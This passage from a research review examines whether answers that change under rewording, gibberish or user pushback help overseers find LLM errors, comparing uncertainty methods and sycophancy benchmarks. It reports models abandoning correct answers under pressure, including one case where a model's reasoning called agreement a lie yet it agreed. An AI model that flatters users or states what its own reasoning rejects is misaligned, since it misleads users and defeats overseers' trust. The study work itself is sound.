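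1. Ask ChatGPT for nine paraphrases, which makes ten versions including the original.
2. Have the model answer each version several times, and draw one answer per version at random.
3. Score the similarity of every pair of questions and every pair of answers.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities, so that a random walker at one version is more likely to step to a similar one. This gives a table $P_x$ for steps between questions and a table $P_y$ for steps between answers.
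5. For each version $i$, find the probability $p_i$ that a walker who takes one step between answers and then one between questions ends up back at $i$.

The uncertainty score is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \log p_i,\qquad p_i=(P_yP_x)_{ii},$$

averaged over many random draws of the answers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each question has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.6 to each of the other nine. If all ten answers are identical, the walker's first step is completely random, every $p_i$ is 0.1, and $H$ is 2.30. If the ten answers have nothing in common, the walker can't leave its starting point on the first step, each $p_i$ is $1/6.4$, or about 0.156, and $H$ rises to 2.90.

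If every similarity between the ten questions had been 1, $H$ would have been 2.30 regardless of the answers. The method therefore needs paraphrases that differ noticeably from one another. To produce them, Song and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that repeatedly swaps or deletes keywords and splices the resulting sentences together. It achieved a higher AUROC than ordinary paraphrasing on all three question sets where they compared the two. But deleting a word, or replacing it with a broader or narrower term, can easily change the question's meaning.

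When ChatGPT paraphrased the questions and GPT-3.5 answered them, Inv-Entropy had AUROCs of 0.788 on trivia, 0.780 on multiple-choice exam questions, 0.740 on science questions, 0.703 on Natural Questions and 0.695 on school maths. Reversing the direction of the reasoning barely helped on trivia, where the ordinary direction scored 0.786, but helped more on the other sets. With only one answer per version of each question, the score on the exam questions fell from 0.780 to 0.604, so that result depended on having several answers per version as well as on rewording.

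These AUROCs are well above chance, though an overseer would still miss many errors or check many correct answers. They don't show that altering questions is worth the extra work, since Wang and Zhang compared 24 uncertainty methods, some of which need much less computation, and found that none was best in every setting.

### Unstable answers and difficult problems

SPUQ and similar methods are designed to detect wrong answers. A signal might also show which correct answers were lucky, and the best evidence for this comes from Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* They used 500 problems from each of two collections of competition maths, HARP and E2H-AMC. They reworded each problem seven times, and a separate check confirmed that the answer stayed the same.

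Seven answers make 21 pairs. Perturbation inconsistency is the share of pairs that disagree:

$$\text{inconsistency}=1-\frac{\text{number of matching pairs}}{\binom{7}{2}}.$$

In one HARP problem, a complex number $z$ satisfies $12|z|^2=2|z+2|^2+|z^2+1|^2+31$, and the task is to find $z+6/z$. The correct answer is −2, option E. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chose E on the original problem. It then answered the seven rewordings as follows.

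| Rewording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Different phrasing | E |
| Equation placed before the question | A |
| Equivalent notation | E |
| Outline with headings | A |
| Dialogue between two people | none found |
| Options in a table | A |
| Chinese translation | none found |

The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three. Blanks never count as matching, even with each other. That leaves 4 matching pairs out of 21, so the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81. Without the two blanks, it would have been 0.60. A blank may mean only that the software couldn't find the answer in the model's reply, so a high inconsistency can partly reflect untidy formatting.

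Bao and colleagues compared inconsistency with problem difficulty, which they measured as the share of other models, from a group of eight, that got the problem wrong. Leaving out the model under test kept its own mistakes from creating a correlation. The average rank correlation was 0.557 on E2H-AMC and 0.532 on HARP, and it was positive for every model they tested. It was weaker but still positive in reading comprehension, logic and general knowledge, at 0.24 to 0.48.

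The correlation hardly weakened among problems that the model had answered correctly, averaging 0.486, compared with 0.179 among problems answered incorrectly. So when a model gets a problem right but answers rewordings of it inconsistently, other models tend to do worse on that problem. This is consistent with the correct answer having been lucky. In the Qwen example, six of the eight models had got the problem wrong.

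But a model can solve a hard problem by sound reasoning, and an overseer who used inconsistency to find mistakes would waste time checking that answer. A model can also get an easy problem wrong. Another HARP problem gives $\sqrt{x+2}=2$ and asks for $(x+2)^2$, which is 16. Qwen3-8B was the only one of the eight models to get the original wrong, but it got all seven rewordings right, so the inconsistency was zero. That score correctly marks the problem as easy, but an overseer could not tell from it that the original answer was wrong.

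The flip rate would have caught this mistake, because the answers to all seven rewordings differed from the original answer. Perturbation inconsistency compares the answers to the rewordings only with each other. An overseer deciding whether to trust a particular answer should therefore include that answer in the comparison.

Bao and colleagues also tried using consistency to decide which questions to send to a stronger model, GPT-5.5. They sent questions with middling consistency, because the stronger model often fails on the hardest ones too, and on the easiest ones it sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. For Phi-4, one of two small models tested, this raised accuracy to 76.4%, compared with 72.1% for sending questions at random. For Qwen3-8B, the advantage was only about 0.3 percentage points, or one question in 280.

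### Whether current models still have the problem

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, and newer ones may no longer have this problem. Golsefid's results offer some support for this. o4-mini scored 0.980 on the original maths problems and 0.965 on paraphrased versions, with heavier paraphrases given more weight.

Humanity's First Exam, the November 2026 test by Kelly and colleagues, shows that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when all sixteen tries at a group of four versions had to be right. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

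That model's results also show why repeating a question may not be enough. Given four tries at each question, it got 97.9% right at least once and 97.5% right every time. Its answers hardly changed between tries, so an overseer who only repeated questions would have found very few of its mistakes. Yet it did not fail completely on any group of four versions of a question. In most groups where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it had trouble with only one version and got the other three right on every try.

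This is close to what Cox and colleagues' overfitting argument predicts. The argument exactly fits the 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. Longer reasoning made models more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all sixteen tries 63% of the time at low effort and 81% at high effort, although it was nearly always right at least once at both settings.

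However, Kelly and colleagues sometimes changed a question's picture or details, not just its wording, so that the correct answer changed too. In those cases, an overseer without an answer key couldn't detect a mistake by comparing answers. Some versions may also have been harder than others. In one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together had only 11. When so many models fail the same version, the most likely explanation is that the version is difficult, not that each model is sensitive to its wording.

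Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models answered every version correctly in 83% to 97% of the groups that contained only text. People working alone also made mistakes, getting about 91% of the original versions right.

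## Whether flips add anything to measured uncertainty

Carter and colleagues complained that the fragility index mostly repeats the p-value, and a similar objection applies to flips. An overseer can already ask a question several times in the same words and see how often the answers disagree. If the answers that flip under rewording are the ones that already vary on repetition, rewording takes more work and gives the overseer the same information.

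Rewording the question about Jay-Z and Kendrick Lamar helped reveal GPT-3's uncertainty, because the model usually gave the same answer to any one wording but different answers to different wordings. If a model instead gives each of two answers half the time, whatever the wording, repeating the question exposes the uncertainty and rewording adds nothing. The value of flips therefore depends on how many real questions are like the one about Jay-Z, with answers that vary more between wordings than between repetitions.

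### The cheaper signals

Token probabilities require the least computation, because multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer without any extra calls to the model. But Wang and Zhang point out that token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

Models also assign token probabilities to words rather than meanings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model assessing a patient. With one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. With an equivalent prompt, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total probability of an urgent response is still 0.60. A flip test that compared phrases would therefore count a flip even though the assessment had not changed. In Dixon's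 experiments with two models, probabilities grouped by meaning stayed largely stable when prompts were paraphrased, and they were more useful than the confidence figure the same model stated.

That printed figure is called stated confidence, and it needs only one reply. Wang and Zhang compared four ways of asking. The one that worked best with a single reply was to request several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities adding up to 1.

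Semantic entropy measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings. A second model sorts the answers into groups, putting two together if each implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy}=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Suppose three of five replies name Canberra as Australia's capital, in various phrasings, and two name Sydney. The entropy over the cities named is 0.67. It would be zero if all five replies named the same city and 1.61 if each named a different one.

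| Signal | What it requires | Extra calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | A request for a number | None or one |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated replies and a way to compare meanings | Usually about five |
| Flip rate | The same, plus rewordings that keep the meaning | Usually five or more, plus the cost of rewording |

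*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls methods low-cost if they need at most one extra call and medium-cost if they need several. Its table lists SPUQ as low-cost, although SPUQ needs a reply to every altered question. Wang and Zhang rate SPUQ as medium, the same as semantic entropy. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a perturbation method needed 7.3 calls on average, compared with five for repeated sampling. On one model, the perturbation method took almost 18 hours of computing and repeated sampling took about 13.

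Repeated sampling isn't always better than the signals that take the least compute. On trivia questions answered by a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, Ou and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.710 from average token probabilities and 0.699 from semantic entropy. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 0.796 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.747 for a consistency score in its baseline test of Llama-3.1-8B. A flip test therefore has to improve on token probabilities as well as on repeated sampling, at least where the overseer can see those probabilities.

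### Rewording against repetition

Wang and Zhang compared rewording with resampling on nearly equal terms. They tested four models on 500 questions from each of three collections. The resampling methods used five replies to one wording, while SPUQ and Inv-Entropy used one reply to the original question and one to each of four rewordings. They then tested how well each method detected errors in the same set of answers. The figures below for each collection are averages over the four models.

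| Method | Trivia | Multi-step questions | Questions in a conversation | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ (rewording) | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 | 0.776 |
| Inv-Entropy (rewording) | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 | 0.756 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.766 | 0.773 | 0.757 | 0.765 |
| Degree matrix | 0.783 | 0.800 | 0.762 | 0.782 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 | 0.783 |

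The last two methods use a second model to judge whether the replies support or contradict one another. Overall, SPUQ does slightly better than semantic entropy and slightly worse than these two methods, neither of which rewords the prompt.

The overall figures don't show how much the results varied by question type. Wang and Zhang found that both rewording methods beat all nine resampling methods on trivia but did worse than all nine on questions asked during a conversation. Cox and colleagues had also found that rewording helped on short factual questions. A question in a conversation often depends on what came before it ("Where did she go next?"), so a paraphrase may be more likely to garble it, though Wang and Zhang didn't test this explanation.

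GPT-5-mini got about 58 of its 500 trivia questions wrong, so the AUROC from that test alone has a standard error of roughly 0.04. Averaging over twelve tests reduces the uncertainty, but a difference of 0.01 between methods could still easily be noise.

The methods also differ in how they compare answers, which matters about as much as whether they reword the question. SPUQ turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how similar the lists are. The embedding method does the same with repeated replies to the same question and scored 0.765, so rewording may have added about 0.01. Rewording might add more when combined with the better way of comparing answers, but Wang and Zhang's benchmark doesn't include that combination.

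Stated confidence did better than any method in the table. Asking the model five times for several candidate answers with probabilities, and combining the replies, gave an average AUROC of 0.825. The best method overall, SteerConf, reached 0.826. It asks the question under instructions that push the model towards more or less confidence, then multiplies together the average stated confidence, a measure of how steady that confidence is, and the share of replies that give the most common answer. SteerConf therefore uses a kind of flip, but it had almost no advantage over asking five times without the steering.

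Adding more paraphrases can make rewording look better than it is, because each paraphrase also adds replies. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds sets of answers intended to contain the right one 90% of the time. The sets were smaller and contained the right answer more often with six paraphrases than with two, but extra replies to the original wording might have helped as much.

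### Ten thousand tokens of gibberish

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) directly studied the link between uncertainty and instability in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They put random strings of three to eight letters in front of questions, excluding recognisable English words, and measured how often eight models got each question right. The strings contained no information about the question, so a reliable model should have ignored them.

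They made ten such texts, each 10,000 tokens long. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), GPQA (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the others. Each model answered each question 20 times without the gibberish and 20 times with it, twice for each text. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting.

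For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the accuracy with gibberish minus the accuracy without it. The average of $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's overall score, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues also calculated what they call instability, in which they don't cancel:

$$\text{instability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

In 28 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the overall score changed by less than three percentage points. The average change in accuracy on individual questions was usually larger. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU-Pro was unchanged to one decimal place, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.3 points after a correction for chance. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88% of the movement.

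The highest instability was 13.6%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on GPQA. This is a poor example of hidden instability, because the model's overall score also rose by 8.5 points, so much of the change was in one direction. Mistral Large 3 had the worst losses, also on GPQA, where its accuracy dropped by an average of 53 points on the tenth of questions that the gibberish harmed most.

Zhang and colleagues had another model examine the errors of GPT-5.4 on questions where accuracy changed by more than 20 points. Of the newly introduced errors, 62% on MMLU-Pro were calculation mistakes and 96% on SimpleQA were factual errors. When GPT-4.1 worked through the MMLU-Pro questions step by step, its instability fell from 4.3% to 1.3%. The headline figures therefore overstate the problem for models that reason at length, although some questions were badly affected even at high reasoning effort.

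Training a model to hold conversations seems to increase instability. It rose from 3.7% in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B to 6.3% after further training, and from 6.7% to 8.4% for Gemma 4 12B. Cox and colleagues had suspected a similar effect based on a single pair of models.

### The noise-floor correction

Instability would be above zero even if the gibberish had no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right. In two sets of 20 tries, it might get nine right and then twelve, an apparent improvement of 15 percentage points. The average difference between two such sets, ignoring its direction, is about 12.5 points. Because instability ignores direction, chance gains and losses don't cancel as they do in the overall score.

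Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor from the 20 replies to each question without gibberish. They drew from these replies at random to form an imitation "before" group and ten imitation "after" groups. All the groups came from the same replies, so any difference between them was due to chance. They repeated this imitation experiment 1,000 times and subtracted its average instability from the real figure.

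| Model and benchmark | Change in overall accuracy | Measured instability | Noise floor | Corrected instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4.20, MMLU-Pro | +0.1 | 8.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 13.6 |

All figures are percentages or percentage points, and small mismatches are due to rounding. Correcting for noise matters most for the models that look most stable. Two thirds of GPT-5.5's measured instability on Humanity's Last Exam was noise, and so was about four fifths of gpt-oss-120b's on GPQA.

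Zhang and colleagues caution that the correction doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the gibberish's effect. When a question's accuracy really falls by 40 points, chance makes the measured fall too large about as often as too small, so there is little inflation to remove, and subtracting the full noise floor takes away too much. But a question that the model got right 20 times out of 20 adds nothing to the estimated floor, even if the model would sometimes miss it in a longer test.

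They therefore checked the worst losses another way, using half the replies to pick the most harmed questions and the other half to measure the harm. For Mistral Large 3 on GPQA, this gave a loss of 62 points instead of 53. Most of the other estimates rose too, so the main correction probably underestimates the losses.

### Why 0.66 became 0.21

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether GPT-5.4's uncertainty before gibberish was added predicted how much its accuracy would change. They measured uncertainty as $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share of correct answers without gibberish. This measure is highest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. Across 1,690 questions, the measure's rank correlation with the squared change in accuracy was 0.66. This seems to strongly support the view that instability gives the same information as ordinary uncertainty.

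Much of the correlation came from using the same replies to measure both uncertainty and the change in accuracy. Suppose the model's true accuracy on a question is 95% and the gibberish has no effect. If the model happens to get three of its 20 original tries wrong, its measured accuracy is 85%, and the question looks more uncertain than it is. When the model then scores its usual 95% with the gibberish, its accuracy also appears to have improved by ten points.

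Chance creates a correlation in another way, by shifting measured accuracy more on uncertain questions. With 20 replies on each side and no real effect, the squared change in accuracy averages 0.025 for a question with a true accuracy of 50% and is always zero for one with 100%. Measuring uncertainty on fresh replies wouldn't remove this correlation.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with both problems by dividing the replies. They used about a third of the original replies to measure uncertainty. They split the remaining original replies and the replies with gibberish into two halves each, and calculated the change in accuracy in each half. Then they multiplied the two changes. A real change tends to have the same sign in both halves, which makes the product positive. Changes due to chance have the same sign about as often as opposite signs, so their products average to zero.

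The correlation fell to 0.21. Anyone who measures uncertainty and flips on the same samples could make the same mistake. An overseer might collect ten replies, calculate their semantic entropy and then count how often the answers to reworded questions disagree with those same ten. The two numbers would be correlated partly because they share those replies, and the overseer might wrongly drop the flip test as redundant.

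But 0.21 is too low as an estimate of the true relationship. Only six or seven replies went into each measure of uncertainty, and random error in either quantity weakens a correlation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even a perfect relationship would have produced only about 0.43. Dividing 0.21 by 0.43 suggests a true correlation of roughly 0.5, in which case uncertainty explains about a quarter of the variation in how far questions move. (This is approximate, because the formula for the ceiling was designed for a different kind of correlation.)

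Uncertainty barely correlated with the direction of the change (−0.08, even on shared samples). An overseer could use uncertainty to predict on which questions the model's performance was more likely to change, but not whether it would improve or worsen.

An overseer also could not use this measure of uncertainty without an answer key, which is needed to calculate $s(1-s)$. The measure is zero whether a model gives ten different wrong answers or the same wrong answer ten times, whereas semantic entropy would be high in the first case and zero in the second. The correlation between semantic entropy and instability could therefore be higher or lower than 0.5.

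### Different questions for different models

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable, with an average correlation of 0.73 between two halves of its replies. Questions that other models had flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than the rest.

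A correlation of zero doesn't quite prove that the models were unstable on different questions, because two models could be unstable on the same questions but change in unrelated directions. Zhang and colleagues also compared different models' lists of the questions that improved most, and did the same for those that worsened most. For a pair of models, the questions on both models' lists made up 9% of all the questions on either. Random lists would give about 5%. If both models had been unstable on exactly the same fifth of the questions, but in unrelated directions, the figure would have been about 33%. So the models share a little of their instability, but most of it is specific to each model.

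This is compatible with Bao and colleagues' finding that inconsistent answers tend to occur on problems other models find hard. But it means that an overseer can't run a flip test on a cheap model and apply the results to an expensive one. It also suggests that flips contain information about the model that an overseer couldn't get by inspecting the question.

### The experiment that would settle it

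Most of what flips reveal about which answers are wrong seems to be available with less computation. In Wang and Zhang's tests, stated confidence beat both rewording methods at finding wrong answers, and so did some ways of comparing repeated replies. Flips appear to add only a little new information, and only for certain kinds of question. Cox and colleagues found AUROC gains of 0.03 to 0.05 for chat models, but they tested old models on short factual questions. Zhang and colleagues show that a model's earlier uncertainty doesn't explain much of its instability. They don't show that the unexplained part helps to find errors, and it may not if a change is as likely to improve an answer as to worsen it.

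A signal that is weaker alone may still be useful in combination, so ranking complete methods against each other can't settle whether flips add anything to measured uncertainty. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how to test whether one signal adds to another. On psychology questions, averaged over three models, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.737 with eight replies, and agreement between replies reached 0.725. Combining the two reached 0.755 with only two replies, so the gain didn't come from extra sampling. Each signal clearly contained information that the other lacked.

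The same design would work for flips. Researchers would fit a formula that predicts whether an answer is wrong, such as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}=a+b_1T+b_2C+b_3S+b_4F,$$

where $T$ is the answer's token probability, $C$ the stated confidence, $S$ the semantic entropy and $F$ the flip rate. They would compare it with a formula that leaves out $F$ and spends the same budget on more repeated replies. If the budget were ten calls, one version might use ten repetitions and the other five repetitions and five rewordings, with fewer if writing and checking the rewordings also took calls. The replies used for $S$ would have to be separate from those used for $F$, and both formulas would have to be tested on new questions.

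The test would need to be large. With about 1,000 wrong answers among several thousand, the standard error of each AUROC would be roughly 0.01, small enough to detect a gain like the one Cox and colleagues found. The researchers should also report results separately for questions on which all the repeated answers agreed. Semantic entropy is zero for all of those questions, so it can't separate self-consistent errors from correct answers, and any errors that flips uncovered there would be ones that repetition had missed.

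## Whether different alterations give the same verdict

An overseer who rewords a question ten times and an overseer who disputes the answer ten times both get a flip rate, but they may end up suspecting different answers. If they do, putting a single flip rate into a formula wrongly treats fragility as one quantity, and calling an answer fragile is incomplete without saying which kind of alteration changes it.

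### No complete list of alterations

The possible alterations of a question can't be fully listed, as a trial's patients can, so a flip count depends on which alterations the tester tries and how the tester measures their size. The same answer tends to look more fragile when the tester tries more alterations.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a search can add. The researchers had seven models write arguments for the wrong options on 2,052 multiple-choice exam questions. Each model then answered the questions in fresh conversations. When it answered correctly, they showed it an argument it had written for a wrong option and asked again. Qwen3.5-35B gave up its correct answer in 17.5% of these challenges and Llama-3.1-8B in 97.3%.

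They then pooled the longest arguments from all seven models and kept, for each question, the one that flipped the most models. The average flip rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, and the ranking changed. Qwen3.5-35B had been the steadiest model, at 15.7% against 21.3% for GPT-5.1. Against the selected arguments, GPT-5.1 was steadiest at 23.6% and Qwen3.5-35B flipped 28.1% of the time. (The increase would probably be smaller for a new model, since these seven also served to select the arguments.)

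The experiment had no matched control that asked the same question again, and its follow-up, "what is then the correct answer?", invites a change of answer. Some of Llama's 97.3% may be due to that wording.

It is just as hard to decide how to measure the size of an alteration. Ten-sentence arguments had an average flip rate of 50.2%, only slightly higher than the 48.4% for single sentences. Longer arguments worked better on two of the Qwen models and made no clear difference to GPT-5.1.

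A typical-case count, like the stochastic version of the fragility index, depends less on the single worst alteration, but it requires a population to sample from. A company could sample its own users' messages, and the result would then apply to those users.

### Opinions and challenges

Huang and Zhang compared different kinds of pushback under the same conditions, in 762,018 replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer (usually the model's own), one line from the user and a request for a final answer. The matched control left out the user's line.

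Most of the questions came from a set of 240 short first-person accounts, and the model had to say whether the narrator had acted wrongly or acceptably. Three of the user's lines stated the opposite verdict, with rising confidence. Three others challenged the answer without stating a verdict, from "Are you sure?" to "I'm certain your answer is not right." The effect of a line is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i,\text{line}}-r_{i,\text{control}}\right),$$

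where $r$ is the share of replays of question $i$ that end with a different verdict from the original answer. Here are the effects of two lines on four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was [the opposite]" | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

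Opinions and challenges rank models' fragility differently. Across ten models, the three opinions gave similar rankings (an average correlation of 0.82), as did the three challenges (0.88), but the average correlation between an opinion and a challenge was −0.01. Of the four models, GPT-5-mini was the most fragile and Sonnet 4.6 the least when tested with opinions, while Haiku 4.5 was the most fragile under challenges and GPT-5-mini showed little fragility.

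That figure has a margin of −0.06 to 0.21, which covers only the choice of questions. Another ten models might well give a different correlation. The result is still striking because only two verdicts were possible. Telling a model that "acceptable" is not right implies that the verdict is "wrong", so the two kinds of line gave it nearly the same information.

One possible reason is that opinions, unlike challenges, name an answer. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested this on SycEval, an earlier benchmark in which a scripted user objects either before or after the model answers. In SycEval's original results, early objections did more damage, but at the two mildest levels only the early objection named an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues added one to the late objection, the share of replies that matched the user's claim rose by 14 to 49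 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the late ones did more damage in three of five tests. The models were small, and Huang and Zhang's lines also differ in how confident the user sounds, so naming an answer may be only part of the explanation.

Stronger wording didn't reliably have more effect either. Haiku 4.5 moved by 36 points when the user leaned hesitantly towards the opposite verdict, 14 when the user was fairly confident and 11 when the user was certain. GPT-5-mini moved most at the middle level. A flip count that recorded the first level at which an answer changed would miss part of the pattern, because a model that changes its answer when the user is hesitant may keep it when the user is certain.

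The format of the final answer also mattered. When Huang and Zhang replaced the free reply with a yes/no question, the correlation between opinions and challenges rose to 0.65. Part of the rise came about because pressure tended to make models answer "no" more often, whether they were asked "was it wrong?" or "was it acceptable?". For only the phrasing in which this tendency can't create extra flips, the correlation was 0.34.

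### Decided and undecided questions

Before applying any pressure, Huang and Zhang asked each model every moral question 21 times. They called a model undecided on a question if at least four answers went against the majority. The fairly confident opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on questions where the model was undecided than on those where all 21 answers agreed. For the mild challenge in the table, the difference was 36.5 points.

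Even so, for the three models that opinions moved most, the unanimous questions accounted for 53% to 61% of the total effect, because they made up most of the test. Opinions moved Sonnet 5 by 91.7 points on its ten undecided questions and by only 17.5 on the unanimous ones. In one unanimous question, the narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable 21 times out of 21, then called it wrong after one line from a fairly confident user.

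A model's overall score therefore depends on the mix of questions. With those two rates, Sonnet 5 would score about 21 points on a test where 5% of the questions were undecided and the rest unanimous, and about 55 on one where half were undecided. Two benchmarks could give the same model scores this far apart while using the same pushback.

The unanimous questions are also evidence on whether flips tell an overseer anything that measures of ordinary uncertainty don't. An overseer who repeated the wound question 21 times would have measured a semantic entropy of zero. Pushback revealed something that repetition had missed, although 21 matching answers are compatible with a different answer given up to 13% of the time. These moral questions have no answer key for checking whether the flip pointed to an error.

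### Different edits to the same question

An overseer has to rank answers, so it matters more whether alterations agree about individual questions than whether they agree about models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models assigned blame in the original and eleven edited versions of each story.

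Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. This is no more than expected from noise, since the models' verdicts changed on 4% to 13% of stories even when the text was unaltered. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in the first person without the forum's slang, flipped 24.3%. In 37.9% of the stories, the verdict stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped under the retelling, so an overseer who tested only with surface edits would have judged these verdicts stable.

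Two reviewers checked 100 edited stories and found that every one kept the central conflict. Changing the narrator may still alter who a reader thinks is telling the truth, so some of the resulting changes in verdict could be reasonable.

Changing how the model was asked for a verdict made an even bigger difference. Only 35.7% of verdicts matched across three ways of asking, one of which gave the model the story without instructions. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the sample contained equal numbers of each type of verdict and so overrepresented rare and difficult cases. Another model also had to sort the free-form replies into categories on which human readers agreed only 66% of the time.

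Questions with known answers show a similar split. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, rewording medical terms in everyday language lowered the accuracy of four small models by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Placing a false health claim before the same questions lowered it by 7.2 points, even though a note labelled the claim as unsupported.

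### Counting rounds of pushback

The closest equivalent to a fragility index for conversations is the number of rounds a model holds its position. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which runs 500 scripted conversations of five rounds each. Its main score, the turn of flip, is the average round in which a model first departs from the position it should hold. A second score counts how often the model changes sides, which distinguishes a model that gives in once from one that switches repeatedly.

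There are three kinds of conversation. In debates, the model defends an assigned position while the user repeats the same disagreement. In the other two, the user's question rests on a stereotype or a false premise, which the user then defends with personal experience and similar appeals. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 4.90 in debates, close to the maximum of five, but 1.32 on stereotypes and 2.35 on false premises. For the eleven chat models with all three scores, the rank correlations between the kinds of conversation range from 0.47 to 0.65. The tests therefore agree moderately, partly because two small models did badly on nearly everything.

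A low score can mean that the model was wrong from the start, not that it abandoned a correct answer. Two models averaged below 1 on stereotypes, so they must often have failed in their first reply, before the user applied any pressure. A fragility count should start only once the model has given the right answer.

Five rounds may also be too few. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a second AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 rounds. This second model read each reply and chose its next tactic from a menu of 24, including appeals to emotion and to common knowledge. A conversation ended early if the model being tested collapsed, meaning that it asserted the false claim as a general truth. For each kind of conversation, the table gives the percentage of 100 conversations in which the tested model had collapsed by round 5 and by round 25.

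| Model | False premise, round 5 | False premise, round 25 | Stereotype, round 5 | Stereotype, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The false-premise figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model didn't state the correct position at the start. All four columns rank the models in the same order, which is some evidence that resistance to this sort of pressure is a property of the model. However, only four models were tested, and one of them, Sonnet 5, also played the user and judged the replies.

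The number of rounds a model holds out depends heavily on the tester, so the count means little unless one knows who the tester was. When Tang and colleagues challenged DeepSeek V4 Pro in false-premise conversations, it collapsed within five rounds in 20% of them against SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts, 50% against the adaptive user, and 33% when the adaptive user was limited to four tactics.

These collapses often had little to do with uncertainty about the facts. For three of the four models, Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning behind many of the replies. When these models collapsed on a false premise, their reasoning still contained the correct fact in 83% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini and 50% for Sonnet 5. In one conversation, DeepSeek agreed in round 12 that traffic lights weigh the cars on the road. It had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and had planned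 a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. A flip like this is a sign that the model defers to users, but poor evidence that its original answer was wrong.

A model can also look steady under a single line of pushback and still give way in a longer conversation. GPT-6 Astra flipped only twice in 24,000 of Huang and Zhang's moral replays. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model in conversations with five user messages, in which a simulated user asks for advice and gradually pushes for a preferred answer. Each of the eight models tested, including GPT-6 Astra, gave way to unsupported pressure in at least 14% of the 390 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy. The two tests also covered different topics, so the gap can't all be due to persistence.

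### When a model should change its mind

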